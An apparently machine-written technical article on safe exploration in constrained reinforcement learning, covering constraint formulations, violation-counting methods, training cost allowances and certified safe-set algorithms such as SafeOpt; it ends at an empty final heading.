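# Learning fast while obeying a constraint: exploration strategies in reinforcement learning

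## Why learning fast and obeying a constraint conflict

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. For a robot arm, the state might be the angles of its joints, the action a set of motor commands, and the reward one point for every finished part. The agent picks actions using a policy, which assigns to each state either a single action or a probability for each available action. The agent learns by changing its policy to earn more reward.

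Experience usually comes in episodes, separate attempts that each begin from a fresh starting state. The number of steps in an episode is the horizon, H, and the rewards of an episode add up to its return. Chance plays a part in the environment and in many policies, so the same policy earns different returns on different attempts. The agent's objective is therefore the expected return, the average over very many episodes. (Some tasks never end. For those the usual objective is a sum in which later rewards count for less.)

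The agent has to collect its own data, and *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi et al., 2021) describes this as often what limits its final performance. An agent that has seen only one part of its environment can only find a good policy for that part. So it needs to explore, which means choosing actions partly for what it can learn from them rather than only for the reward it expects now. Even when there is no constraint to obey, the agent gives up reward it already knows how to get each time it explores.

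The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, takes a random action on a small fraction of steps and the action that looks best on the rest. Amin and colleagues use Sebastian Thrun's 1992 distinction between undirected and directed exploration. Epsilon-greedy is undirected because it explores without considering what the agent knows little about. Directed exploration takes this into account, for instance by adding a reward bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried.

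Sample efficiency is how little interaction with the environment an agent needs to reach a given performance. Experimenters tend to measure this interaction in steps, and theorists often measure it in episodes. For example, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) bounds the number of episodes an algorithm needs to return a policy within a chosen distance of the best one. Both measures count interaction, such as a real robot's movement, and exclude computation, even an hour of it between two steps.

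### Adding a constraint

A bad exploratory action in a video game loses some points, but one by a robot helicopter can crash it. For this reason, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, included "safe exploration" among its research problems, though it noted that this was arguably already the most studied problem on the list. According to the paper, engineers often avoid the problem by hard-coding a response, such as making the helicopter climb whenever it gets too low. That works when the designers can list everything that might go wrong, which they probably can't for an agent running a power grid. The paper also uses an example to show why the problem shouldn't be hopeless. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs very little prior knowledge of tigers to see which is safer.

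Amodei later worked with Alex Ray and Joshua Achiam at OpenAI on a standard way to write the problem down. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a formalism from the 1990s. Beside the reward, the environment returns a second number at each step, the cost, which might be 1 when the robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The task is then

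$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $J_r$ its expected return, $J_c$ its expected total cost over an episode, and $d$ the cost limit that the designer sets. With $d = 25$, the robot may touch obstacles on 25 steps per episode on average. (Limits of other kinds, such as one on the probability of a very costly episode, fit into the same frame.)

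A common way to solve this is to fold the constraint into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily the objective penalises cost. When the policy's cost is above $d$, the bracket is positive and the minimisation raises $\lambda$, which increases the penalty. When the cost is below $d$, $\lambda$ falls towards zero and reward dominates again. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the benchmark that came with the paper, explains this with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and trips pay well enough, reckless driving is the profitable policy. With a constraint, the designer instead fixes the acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car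 meets that rate.

Ray and colleagues identify two problems with a fixed penalty. First, nobody can calculate the right penalty from the desired level of safety before running the algorithm. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing at all. Second, even a penalty that eventually produces a well-behaved policy doesn't limit what the agent does during training. An adjustable multiplier addresses the first problem but not, on its own, the second, because it increases only after the measured cost has exceeded the limit.

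### Obeying at the end and obeying throughout

The CMDP as written above constrains one policy, but a training run passes through hundreds or thousands of them, and the limit could apply to all of them or only to the last. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, complain that researchers commonly conflate these two requirements, and give them separate names. "Safe convergence" requires only the final policy to obey the limit, while "safe exploration" requires every policy to obey it from the start of training.

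Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, write the stricter demand as follows. Let $\pi_n$ be the policy the agent runs in episode $n$, and $\pi^*$ the best policy that obeys the constraint. Over $N$ episodes the agent should keep down its regret,

$$R(N)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_n)\bigr),\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_n)\le d\ \text{ for every } n.$$

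Reward and cost get very different treatment here. Lost reward goes into a sum, so a clumsy first hundred episodes adds to the regret and the agent can live with that. Cost has no sum. A very careful episode 400 does nothing to make up for a policy that broke the limit in episode 3. (Since $J_c$ is an average, a policy that obeys the limit can still have an unlucky episode that goes over $d$.)

Whether the constraint must hold during training or only afterward usually depends on where the training happens. In a simulator, a crash only means a reset, so only the policy that is eventually deployed matters. Milosevic and colleagues also put the fine-tuning of language models in this group. OpenAI gives the opposite example of a factory robot that starts its training by moving at random while people work nearby.

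The choice of formalism doesn't make it easier to meet the harder demand of obeying the constraint throughout training. Ray and colleagues say that the CMDP framework defines which policies are acceptable but doesn't provide a way to explore acceptably or to judge whether an agent has done so. Their benchmark therefore scores the final policy's return and cost separately from the average cost per step over all of training. An agent whose final policy scores perfectly can still have a very high average cost during training.

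### Four actions, one of them forbidden

A small example shows where violations during training come from. An agent has four actions, one of which is forbidden, and it doesn't know which. It explores with an epsilon-greedy strategy, picking uniformly at random among all four actions on a fraction e of steps and taking its preferred action, which is permitted, on the rest. Each step on which it takes the forbidden action counts as a violation.

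With e = 0.1, a run of 10,000 steps contains about 1,000 random choices, and about 250 of those are the forbidden action. The obvious way to reduce that number is to explore less.

| e | Steps | Random choices | Random tries of each action | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 250 |

Cutting e to 0.01 reduces the violations to 25, but the agent also tries each of the other actions at random only 25 times. To try them as often as before, it needs 100,000 steps, and by then it has again committed 250 violations. In a run of N steps, the agent randomly tries each of the four actions, including the forbidden one, about eN/4 times. Violations therefore match the number of random tries of each other action, whatever the value of e. Starting with a high e and lowering it over time doesn't help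 either, because this only changes when the random choices happen, and a quarter of them are still the forbidden action.

With undirected exploration, the agent commits a fixed number of violations for each unit of information it gains, and lowering the exploration rate only spreads them over a longer run. *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that epsilon-greedy keeps choosing sub-optimal actions with small probability in the long run. In this example the forbidden action is one of them, so the violations continue.

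Longer episodes make this much worse. Suppose the agent chooses among four actions at each of H = 10 steps, where one action is right and one of the other three is forbidden, and it collects a reward only if it takes the right action at every step. If it begins by acting purely at random, its chance of succeeding in an episode is 1 in 4^10, or about one in a million. Each episode contains 2.5 violations on average, so the agent should expect about 2.6 million violations before its first reward. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the general result: the number of samples needed can grow polynomially with the number of states for directed exploration, but in general grows exponentially for undirected exploration. Many tasks are milder than these hard cases, and the same text adds that plain epsilon-greedy is often reasonably efficient in practice, because instabilities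 in the neural network that estimates the value of each action produce some extra exploration.

To change the ratio, the agent has to direct its exploration. Suppose it records violations and drops an action after ten of them. Violations then stop at 10, however long it keeps studying the two permitted alternatives. If it had some reason to suspect the forbidden action beforehand, as with the book about tigers, the count could be lower, possibly zero.

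But directing exploration can also worsen the ratio. If an agent gets a bonus for rarely tried actions and ignores cost, it has an extra incentive to take the forbidden action because it has seldom taken it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that R-max, a well-known directed method that treats unexplored actions as if they were excellent, makes no attempt to avoid danger, and neither does epsilon-greedy. The paper also suggests that more sophisticated strategies, which follow one exploratory plan over many steps, might do more harm than random actions, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan can go further wrong. The agent needs to explore in a way that accounts for cost as well as for what it doesn't know.

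### How speed and caution pull on each other

Learning faster can also help an agent obey the constraint. The agent above commits 250 violations because it makes 1,000 random choices. If it could learn as much from 100, it would commit 25. Alex Ray, posting on the forum LessWrong as Aray, wrote that "sample efficiency gains are probably also safe exploration gains". He mentioned a joke that current methods learn not to run into a wall by running into a wall millions of times. He qualified his claim with "for the moment", because he expected that designers might eventually have to make the agent learn more slowly about other things so that it could learn faster about what is unsafe.

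Some experiments comparing model-based and model-free agents fit the optimistic half of this. Model-based agents learn to predict how the environment responds and plan with those predictions, while model-free agents adjust the policy directly from experience. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) reports that on Point Goal1, a simulated task, the model-based methods converged after 5,000 steps, plus 5,000 steps of data from a random policy, while a model-free method with a Lagrange multiplier took 4 million. The model-free methods also had several orders of magnitude more constraint violations. *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2021) likewise found that its model-based method needed far fewer training samples and had a much lower total cost than several model-free baselines.

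Neither comparison isolates the effect of speed. A learned model shortens training, but it also lets the agent predict violations before acting, which would reduce them even if training took just as long.

Another participant in the same LessWrong thread went further than Ray and suggested that safe exploration might not be a separate problem from learning well. If a catastrophe counts as a large enough loss of reward, any learner with low regret has to avoid catastrophes while still gathering information. This seems mathematically right, but someone has to choose how many points of reward to subtract for a catastrophe. That penalty works like the fixed collision fine and is hard to set for the same reason.

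The conflict arises when the agent must obey the constraint from the first step. In the four-action example, suppose the agent knows that its preferred action is permitted and that one of the other three is forbidden, but not which one. If it may commit no violations, then without further information it can only repeat the preferred action forever. It therefore learns nothing about the two permitted alternatives, either of which might give ten times the reward.

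Realistic problems have a milder form of the same trap. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates it with a learner that must drive a car to a goal among obstacles without knowing exactly how the car handles. Several models of the car fit the data so far, and a route that is safe under most of them causes a collision under one. A learner that has to be safe under every plausible model must reject that route. But driving it might have ruled out the model that predicts the collision, so avoiding the route can leave the learner just as uncertain, unless it can get the same information somewhere safer.

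Early penalties have a similar effect. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) argue that existing constraints often make agents too cautious and slow to learn. They say heavy penalties for the first violations can deter an agent from whole regions where risk and high reward lie close together, trapping it in a poor policy.

*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives evidence that some methods slow learning more than safety requires. The paper studies a safety layer, a component that alters the agent's proposed actions before they take effect. In simulation, a less restrictive version of the layer sped up learning without making the agent less safe. In some settings it improved safety, because the agent could leave the constraint boundary more quickly. The paper claims a better trade-off only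 for its own experimental setting.

Milosevic and colleagues dispute another common assumption, that obeying the constraint during training leaves the agent with a worse final policy. They reason that an agent that reaches the limit too soon is more likely to get stuck in a mediocre solution there, so their algorithm keeps its policies away from the limit early on and lets them approach it gradually. They report that the agent obeys the constraint during training and achieves high final returns. High final returns are little evidence of fast learning, though, and the algorithm belongs to a model-free family whose sample efficiency the paper describes as relatively low.

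## Writing down the constraint and what is allowed during training

Suppose a warehouse robot carries goods from the shelves to a packing station. The short route crosses a pedestrian lane and the long route goes around it. The designer wants the robot to keep out of the lane, so each step in the lane has a cost of 1, and the short route has a total cost of 50. The designer could write this requirement as several different constraints, some of which allow the robot to cross the lane every day while it explores.

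### Five forms of constraint

The loosest form limits only the average over a whole training run of N episodes:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}J_c(\pi_n)\le d.$$

With d = 25, the robot can explore recklessly and cross the lane in every episode of the first half of training, as long as it takes the long route in every episode of the second half.

A limit on the expected cost in every episode, $J_c(\pi_n)\le d$ for every $n$, rules this out. But the robot may still toss a coin at the start of each episode and take the short route on heads. Each episode then costs either 50 or nothing with equal probability, so its expected cost is exactly 25. If the short route earns more reward, tossing the coin earns more on average than always taking the long route. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, note more generally that the best policy under such a constraint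 may have to choose at random.

If one crossing could injure someone, the designer may prefer to limit the probability that the robot enters the lane at all. With $U$ as the set of unsafe states, the constraint is

$$\Pr\bigl(s_t\in U\ \text{for at least one step } t\bigr)\le\delta.$$

The coin-tossing robot violates this constraint for any δ below one half. However, the probability depends only on whether the robot enters the lane, not on how long it stays, so once it has entered, the constraint places no further restriction on that episode. The limit also applies to each episode separately, so δ = 0.01 permits about ten episodes in which the robot enters the lane in a training run of 1,000.

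*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows how to keep the probability of at least one unsafe step below a limit δ by keeping the expected number of unsafe steps below δ. This works because the probability is never larger than the expected number, but it rejects some acceptable policies. For example, a robot that strays into the lane for ten steps in one episode out of 200 has a probability of 0.005 but an expected number of 0.05. If δ is 0.01, the robot meets the probability limit but exceeds the limit on the expected number. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) also stresses that the two formulations are not equivalent, and extends an existing training method to work with the probability directly.

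A limit at every step is stricter again:

$$c(s_t,a_t)\le d\quad\text{for every } t,\ \text{with probability } 1.$$

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives a minimum distance from obstacles and a maximum drug dose as examples of limits an agent must obey. The agent can explore freely among actions it knows are within the limit, but it is allowed no violations while learning about other actions.

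The two surveys disagree about whether per-step limits are harder than limits on a total. The 2025 survey calls them significantly harder, because they must hold however chance turns out. Wachi and colleagues call them easier to handle, in theory and in practice. The surveys are probably describing different difficulties. A per-step limit is harder to satisfy but easier to check, because the algorithm doesn't have to add up costs over the rest of the episode. Wachi and colleagues also show how to turn a hard limit on an episode's total into a per-step one. The agent keeps a running balance that starts at d, subtracts each cost as it occurs, and never takes an action that costs more than the balance. If the limit is 25 and a robot's costs so far add up to 20, its next action can cost at most 5.

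Some rules concern the order of events, and no limit on a sum expresses them well. Researchers write these in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until". If the lane has a gate with a signal, the rule might be

$$\neg\,\text{lane}\;\;\mathbf{W}\;\;\text{clear},$$

which means that the robot stays out of the lane until the signal has shown clear. (W is the weak form of "until", under which the robot also obeys if the signal never clears and it never enters.) After the signal, the robot may explore the lane as it likes. If it enters one step early, it has broken the rule for that episode and nothing it does later repairs that. To follow the rule, the agent needs a memory of whether the signal has come, usually as an extra entry in the state. The same language covers per-step limits, which become "always, cost at most d", and designers can build shields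 from such formulas.

### Counting violations with and without cancellation

An algorithm that can't promise to meet the limit in every episode may come with a bound on its total violation over training. There are two ways to compute that total:

$$V_{\text{signed}}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(J_c(\pi_n)-d\bigr),\qquad V_{+}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max\bigl(0,\;J_c(\pi_n)-d\bigr).$$

If the limit is 25 and a robot runs four policies, one per episode, with expected costs of 50, 0, 50 and 0, the differences from the limit are +25, −25, +25 and −25. The signed sum is 0, even though two of the four policies exceeded the limit, while the sum of the positive parts is 50. As Efroni and colleagues point out, a small positive-part sum guarantees a small signed sum, but the reverse does not hold.

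Lagrangian methods can produce this pattern on their own. The multiplier keeps reacting to the measured cost, so the policy can swing between too reckless and too cautious. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, explain that the average over all the policies converges while the individual policies keep swinging around the solution. Reward regret can cancel in the same way, because a policy that breaks the limit may earn more than the best policy that obeys it. In their simulations of simple environments, the standard algorithms did not achieve sublinear regret once cancellation was ruled out. (A sublinear total grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average per episode goes to zero.)

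Efroni and colleagues had already encountered this problem in 2020. They bounded the positive parts for two algorithms that solve a constrained planning problem in each episode. For two algorithms that adjust multipliers and need less computation, they could bound only the signed sum, and they left the stronger result as an open question. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) gave a positive-part bound for one multiplier-based algorithm, which the 2024 paper described as computationally inefficient. The 2024 algorithm reduces the swings by adding a bonus for randomness in the policy and a term that discourages large multipliers. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) instead keeps a buffer below the limit and shrinks it during training.

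Signed counts remain common. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (2024) cites four papers from 2020 to 2022 that use them. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* adds up the signed differences and replaces a negative total with zero, so episodes below the limit can still offset episodes above it. Its "strict feasibility" result guarantees zero violation for the policy returned at the end, but not for the policies run during training. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) uses a signed count for its main result and a positive-part count for a modified algorithm.

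| Guarantee | Count | Bound on total violation over N episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, planning algorithms | Positive parts | Grows as √N |
| Efroni and colleagues, multiplier algorithms | Signed | Grows as √N |
| Müller and colleagues (2023) | Positive parts | Grows as √N |
| *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs*, modified version | Positive parts | Grows as √N |
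| Müller and colleagues (2024) | Positive parts | Sublinear |
| *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* | Positive parts | Nearly constant |
| *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* | Signed, with a floor of zero | Constant |

The √N entries omit logarithmic factors. Under a √N bound, quadrupling the number of episodes only doubles the total violation allowed. The bound doesn't specify when violations happen, so they could all come in the first week.

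The positive-part count also has a loophole because it uses expected costs. The coin-tossing robot has an expected cost of 25 in every episode, so its violation is zero by either count. Yet its actual episodes might cost 50, 0, 50 and 0, the same as those of the robot that alternates between two policies and has a positive-part violation of 50. The modified algorithm in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* uses this loophole by drawing one of several policies at random in each episode, where the original runs them in turn. This removes the cancellation from the mathematics but makes little difference to a pedestrian. If single episodes matter, the designer needs a limit on probabilities or on steps, because a better way of counting violations isn't enough.

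Mestres and colleagues bound the violation of every policy in the training run instead of the sum. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability no later policy exceeds the limit by more than a fixed amount, which depends on the bias and sampling error of the algorithm's estimates. The designer can tighten the limit by that amount in advance. However, the guarantee requires many samples. For a limit on the probability of an unsafe episode, their formula requires about 6,600 episodes per policy update to hold one part of the sampling error to 0.05 with a failure chance of 0.001 per update. The number of episodes required by a second condition in the formula grows with the number of parameters in the policy, so a neural network would need far more.

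### Target rates in place of penalties

So far the designer has had to choose a number such as 25, which means little unless you know how long an episode lasts. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) proposes a simpler way to specify behaviour, developed for video game characters. For each behaviour, the designer writes an indicator cost, equal to 1 on steps where the agent shows the behaviour and 0 on all others, and chooses a target rate between 0 and 1. Roy and Romoff (2022), in a short summary with the same title, give the example of a character that may jump on at most 10% of steps, which lets it jump when it has to but not constantly.

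This works because the expected total of an indicator cost is a probability multiplied by a constant:

$$J_c(\pi)=Z\cdot\Pr(\text{the agent shows the behaviour on a given step}).$$

Without discounting, Z is the number of steps in an episode. A limit of 25 in an episode of 1,000 steps is a rate of 2.5%. Designers who use other kinds of cost sometimes have to train an unconstrained agent first, just to learn what range of costs is normal.

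Roy and colleagues compared this with the usual practice of subtracting a penalty from the reward for each unwanted behaviour. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a separate agent with each combination for 3 million steps.

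| Penalties to tune | Training runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (marker) | 7 | All met the constraint, and many also did well on the task |
| 2 (marker, lava) | 49 | 2 met both constraints and did well on the task |
| 3 (marker, lava, energy) | 343 | None met all constraints and did well on the task |

The last search used about a billion steps and found nothing usable. A constrained run with automatic multipliers took 10 million steps in the same environment, with five constraints instead of three. With seven values per penalty, each additional penalty multiplies the size of the grid by seven. Such a grid is crude, and Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a better search would reduce the work, but someone who searches by hand still needs a full training run to test each guess.

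With multipliers, the agent learned the task and obeyed when it had only one constraint, but when it had all five together, it obeyed and never learned to reach the goal. It settled into a trivial behaviour that it could hardly leave without breaking a constraint. Roy and colleagues solved this by adding another constraint, that the agent must reach its goal in 99% of episodes. This gave the agent an incentive to pass through policies that broke the other constraints and reach better ones that obeyed them all.

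A target rate also counts every occurrence equally. A robot scores 1 whether it brushes a shelf or knocks it over, unless the designer uses separate indicators for the two events or also measures severity.

### Choosing a training allowance

Roy and colleagues could let their agents pass through bad policies because mistakes in a video game harm nobody. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2024), in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make this choice explicit by setting two cost limits, one for training and one for deployment. The training limit is at least as high as the deployment limit, and in a simulator it can be infinite. They compare this to rescue workers who must finish a job in freezing water within three minutes but can practise in warmer water for fifteen minutes.

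Loosening the limit during training can improve the final policy or make it worse. In one small grid world, the agent must cross five river tiles to reach its goal, and the deployment limit is exactly five. Two standard algorithms trained under that limit never left the starting position, while versions that began with a looser limit and tightened it found the way across. In a second grid, the limit was one river tile, and a dry route led around the river. Agents trained under the strict limit found the dry route, but agents on a fixed tightening schedule ended up with a policy that broke the deployment limit.

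The number of violations a designer can allow during training depends on who they would harm. Violations in a simulator harm nobody. On a real machine, the owner pays for repairs and can decide in advance how many to accept. A passerby has usually not agreed to any risk, so the designer cannot accept violations on their behalf.

It also matters whether the damage can be undone. A limit on average damage lets later episodes make up for earlier ones, which makes sense for scratched paint but not for a broken leg. Irreversible damage can also stop the learning. Wachi and colleagues point out that conventional algorithms assume the agent can get from any state to any other, but a robot stuck at the bottom of a stairwell can't get back to the states it was in before.

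Finally, the designer has to decide whether the deployment limit must hold from the first episode. Wachi and colleagues' 2024 list groups algorithms by whether they guarantee safety during training or only after convergence. Those with a guarantee during training typically use per-step limits. None of the listed algorithms that learn by interaction and appear in the shared open-source libraries has this guarantee, so a designer who needs it would have to work from a researcher's own code.

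What the warehouse robot is allowed to do during training depends on the stage. In simulation, there is no limit on lane entries or collisions with shelves. If the simulator is good enough, training can end there. Mestres and colleagues transferred policies from simulation to a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training, although their implementation did not meet all the assumptions behind their guarantee.

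Suppose the robot does need another 200 episodes on the real floor. The deployment limit is 2 light collisions with shelves per episode, and the owner will accept 600 collisions over the whole of this stage. If the limit falls in a straight line from its starting value $d_t$ to 2, Shperberg and colleagues bound the total by

$$\frac{200\,(d_t+2)}{2}+\text{overshoot}.$$

With no overshoot, a total of 600 collisions gives $d_t=4$. If the algorithm exceeds its current limit by up to half a collision per episode, the overshoot can use up to 100 of the 600, so the starting limit must drop to 3.

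The overshoot is hard to know. For constrained policy optimization (CPO), an algorithm that keeps each policy update small, the proven bound on the overshoot per episode contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where γ is the discount applied to later costs. At γ = 0.99 that factor is 10,000. With a typical step size of 0.01, the bound allows about 14 extra collisions per episode even if the update raises the expected cost of an action by at most 0.01 in any state. A bound that loose is useless when the limit is 4, so the designer would do better to measure the overshoot in simulation and leave some room for error.

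The lane needs a stricter rule because a person could be in it. If the robot has a 1% chance per episode of entering at the wrong moment, there is only a 13% chance that it never does so in 200 episodes. To be 99% sure of no such entry, the designer would need a limit of about 0.005% per episode, and 200 episodes are far too few to check that. The gate rule therefore has to hold from the first episode with people on the floor, and something other than trial and error has to enforce it. The designer could also run the 200 episodes at night, when the building is empty. An early entry would then endanger only the robot, and the gate rule could wait until the first day shift.

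## Checking whether the agent can learn without violations at all

The warehouse robot must obey the gate rule from the first episode with people on the floor. Before choosing an algorithm for a constraint this strict, the designer should check whether any algorithm could obey it and still learn. No algorithm can do both without prior knowledge, which can be proved using two hypothetical warehouses.

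### Two warehouses that look the same

Suppose the robot knows one safe route, which earns 0.5 points per episode, and has never gone through a certain side door. In warehouse A, the door leads to an empty corridor, and the route through it earns 1 point. In warehouse B, the door opens onto a pedestrian lane, and going through it breaks the constraint. The warehouses are otherwise identical, so the robot cannot determine which one it is in before it opens the door.

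Let $p$ be the probability that the robot goes through the door at least once in $N$ episodes. The robot's choices up to that moment depend only on what it has seen, so $p$ is the same in both warehouses. It follows that

$$\Pr(\text{violation in B})=p,\qquad \text{expected regret in A}\;\ge\;(1-p)\,\frac{N}{2}.$$

If the designer tolerates a 1% chance of a violation, $p$ can be at most 0.01, and the robot loses at least 495 points on average over 1,000 episodes in warehouse A. A different exploration strategy only changes $p$, which ranges from 0 for a robot that never explores to nearly 1 for a robot that seeks out whatever it hasn't tried. No value of $p$ makes both the chance of a violation and the average loss small.

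*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a version of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* likewise calls safety without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed".

The argument assumes that a single trip through the door counts as a violation. It may not count as one under a limit on expected cost, because the robot can try the door in some episodes and still stay within the limit on average, as the coin-tossing robot does. But staying within the limit on average doesn't make the door safe to try if a single trip could injure someone.

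### Knowledge that breaks the tie

The robot needs some information that separates A from B before it opens the door.

A known safe policy gives the robot somewhere to start and something to fall back on, but it isn't enough by itself, since the robot already had one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) discusses two algorithms that provably satisfy initially unknown constraints. Both need regular resets, costs that the agent can observe, and a policy that meets the constraint with room to spare.

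If the cost is smooth, meaning that similar actions have similar costs, the robot can estimate the costs of actions it has not tried. This works well for a speed slightly higher than those it has tried, but helps little with a door unlike anything else in the building.

An approximate model rules out some of the possible environments. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the model's error has a known bound and that at least one policy stays safely below the limit in every environment within that bound. For example, a floor plan accurate to half a metre would show what lies behind the side door.

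A better model doesn't always lead to fewer violations, however. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent could take only actions whose estimated risk was below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.01, an agent with a more accurate and confident initial model behaved much less safely than one with a poorer model. It correctly estimated that passing next to a dangerous state was only slightly risky, so it did so more often. The poorer model had apparently provided an extra safety margin. When the experimenters lowered the threshold to 0.0033, the agent with the better model almost never entered an unsafe state and learned faster than any other in the comparison.

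Warning signals help if they arrive early enough. *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments* (2018) considers a robot that senses its surroundings as it moves. To guarantee safety, the robot must never enter a state where it would be unable to avoid hitting something it hasn't yet observed. If a robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2 metres to stop from a speed of 2 metres per second. At a blind corner where it can see only 1 metre ahead, it has to slow to about 1.4 metres per second.

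Finally, the robot can ask someone who knows what is behind the door, and so learn the answer without opening it.

### Growing a certified safe set

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned smoothness into an algorithm called SafeOpt. The agent repeatedly picks an option $x$, such as a setting for a controller, and receives a noisy measurement of its value $f(x)$. Every option it picks must have a value of at least $h$, the safety threshold. The agent begins with a seed set of options known to be safe and a constant $L$ that bounds how quickly the value can change. Ignoring noise for the moment, it can certify an untried option $x'$ if some option $x$ that it has measured satisfies

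$$f(x)-L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert\ge h.$$

Suppose the warehouse robot has a single setting that controls how sharply it takes corners. Its safety value is the clearance it keeps from the shelves beyond the required minimum, so the threshold is 0, and the value changes by at most 1 per unit of the setting. The robot knows that setting 0 is safe and measures a value of 0.5 there. The value can't drop below zero within a distance of 0.5, so every setting up to 0.5 is safe. The robot then tries 0.5 and repeats the calculation. If the true value falls by half a unit per unit of the setting, the certified range grows like this:

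| Setting tried | Measured safety value | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 0.875 | 0.0625 | 0.9375 |

The range keeps growing towards 1, where the true value reaches zero. Suppose settings between 1 and 2 are unsafe, settings between 2 and 3 are safe again, and the best setting is 2.5. The robot never finds that best setting. The value is zero at setting 1 and can't change faster than 1 per unit, so at any setting $x$ below 1 it is at most $1-x$. Measuring at $x$ therefore can't certify any setting past 1 as safe, however narrow the unsafe gap is.

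Noise shrinks the range further. If the robot can only learn each value to within 0.05, it has to subtract 0.05 before it certifies anything, and its range stops growing at 0.9. Sui and colleagues call the options an agent can certify this way the reachable set. They prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt picks only safe options and finds one close to the best in the reachable set after a finite number of tries. They don't guarantee that it finds the best option overall, because no algorithm with the same information could certify anything outside the reachable set.

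SafeOpt estimates the values with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each option a predicted value and a margin of error. SafeOpt then tries the option with the widest margin of error among the certified options that might be the best or that, once measured, might allow it to certify new ones.

The second group matters. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with Safe-UCB, which picks the certified option with the highest plausible value. On 100 random functions with 100 starting points each, Safe-UCB did worse on average. It sometimes got stuck because it didn't choose low-value options at the edge of the safe set, even though measuring them would have enlarged the set. An agent that is optimistic only about reward can therefore fail to learn even when it has a safe path to the best option.

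Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt and Safe-UCB on recorded data. In one test, the options were films, and a recommendation was unsafe if the user had rated the film below the average of all ratings. In another, the options were patterns of electrical stimulation for rats with spinal cord injuries, where bad patterns are often painful. Both algorithms explored much of the reachable set, while an algorithm without a safety constraint soon picked an unsafe option. In the film test, SafeOpt and Safe-UCB still made unsafe recommendations, but very rarely.

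The guarantee depends on having the right $L$. If the designer set it to 0.3 in the cornering example, the agent would treat settings up to about 1.67 as safe after its first measurement, but everything between 1 and 1.67 is unsafe. Setting it to 2 would be safe but slow, since the agent could then rule only settings up to 0.25 safe after that measurement. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises most existing methods for adding a critical parameter of this kind. Sui and colleagues point out that in practice the agent can do without $L$ and rely on the Gaussian process's margins of error. But those margins rest on their own smoothness assumption, which the designer still has to get right. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) also takes $L$ as given.

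### Crossing an unsafe gap

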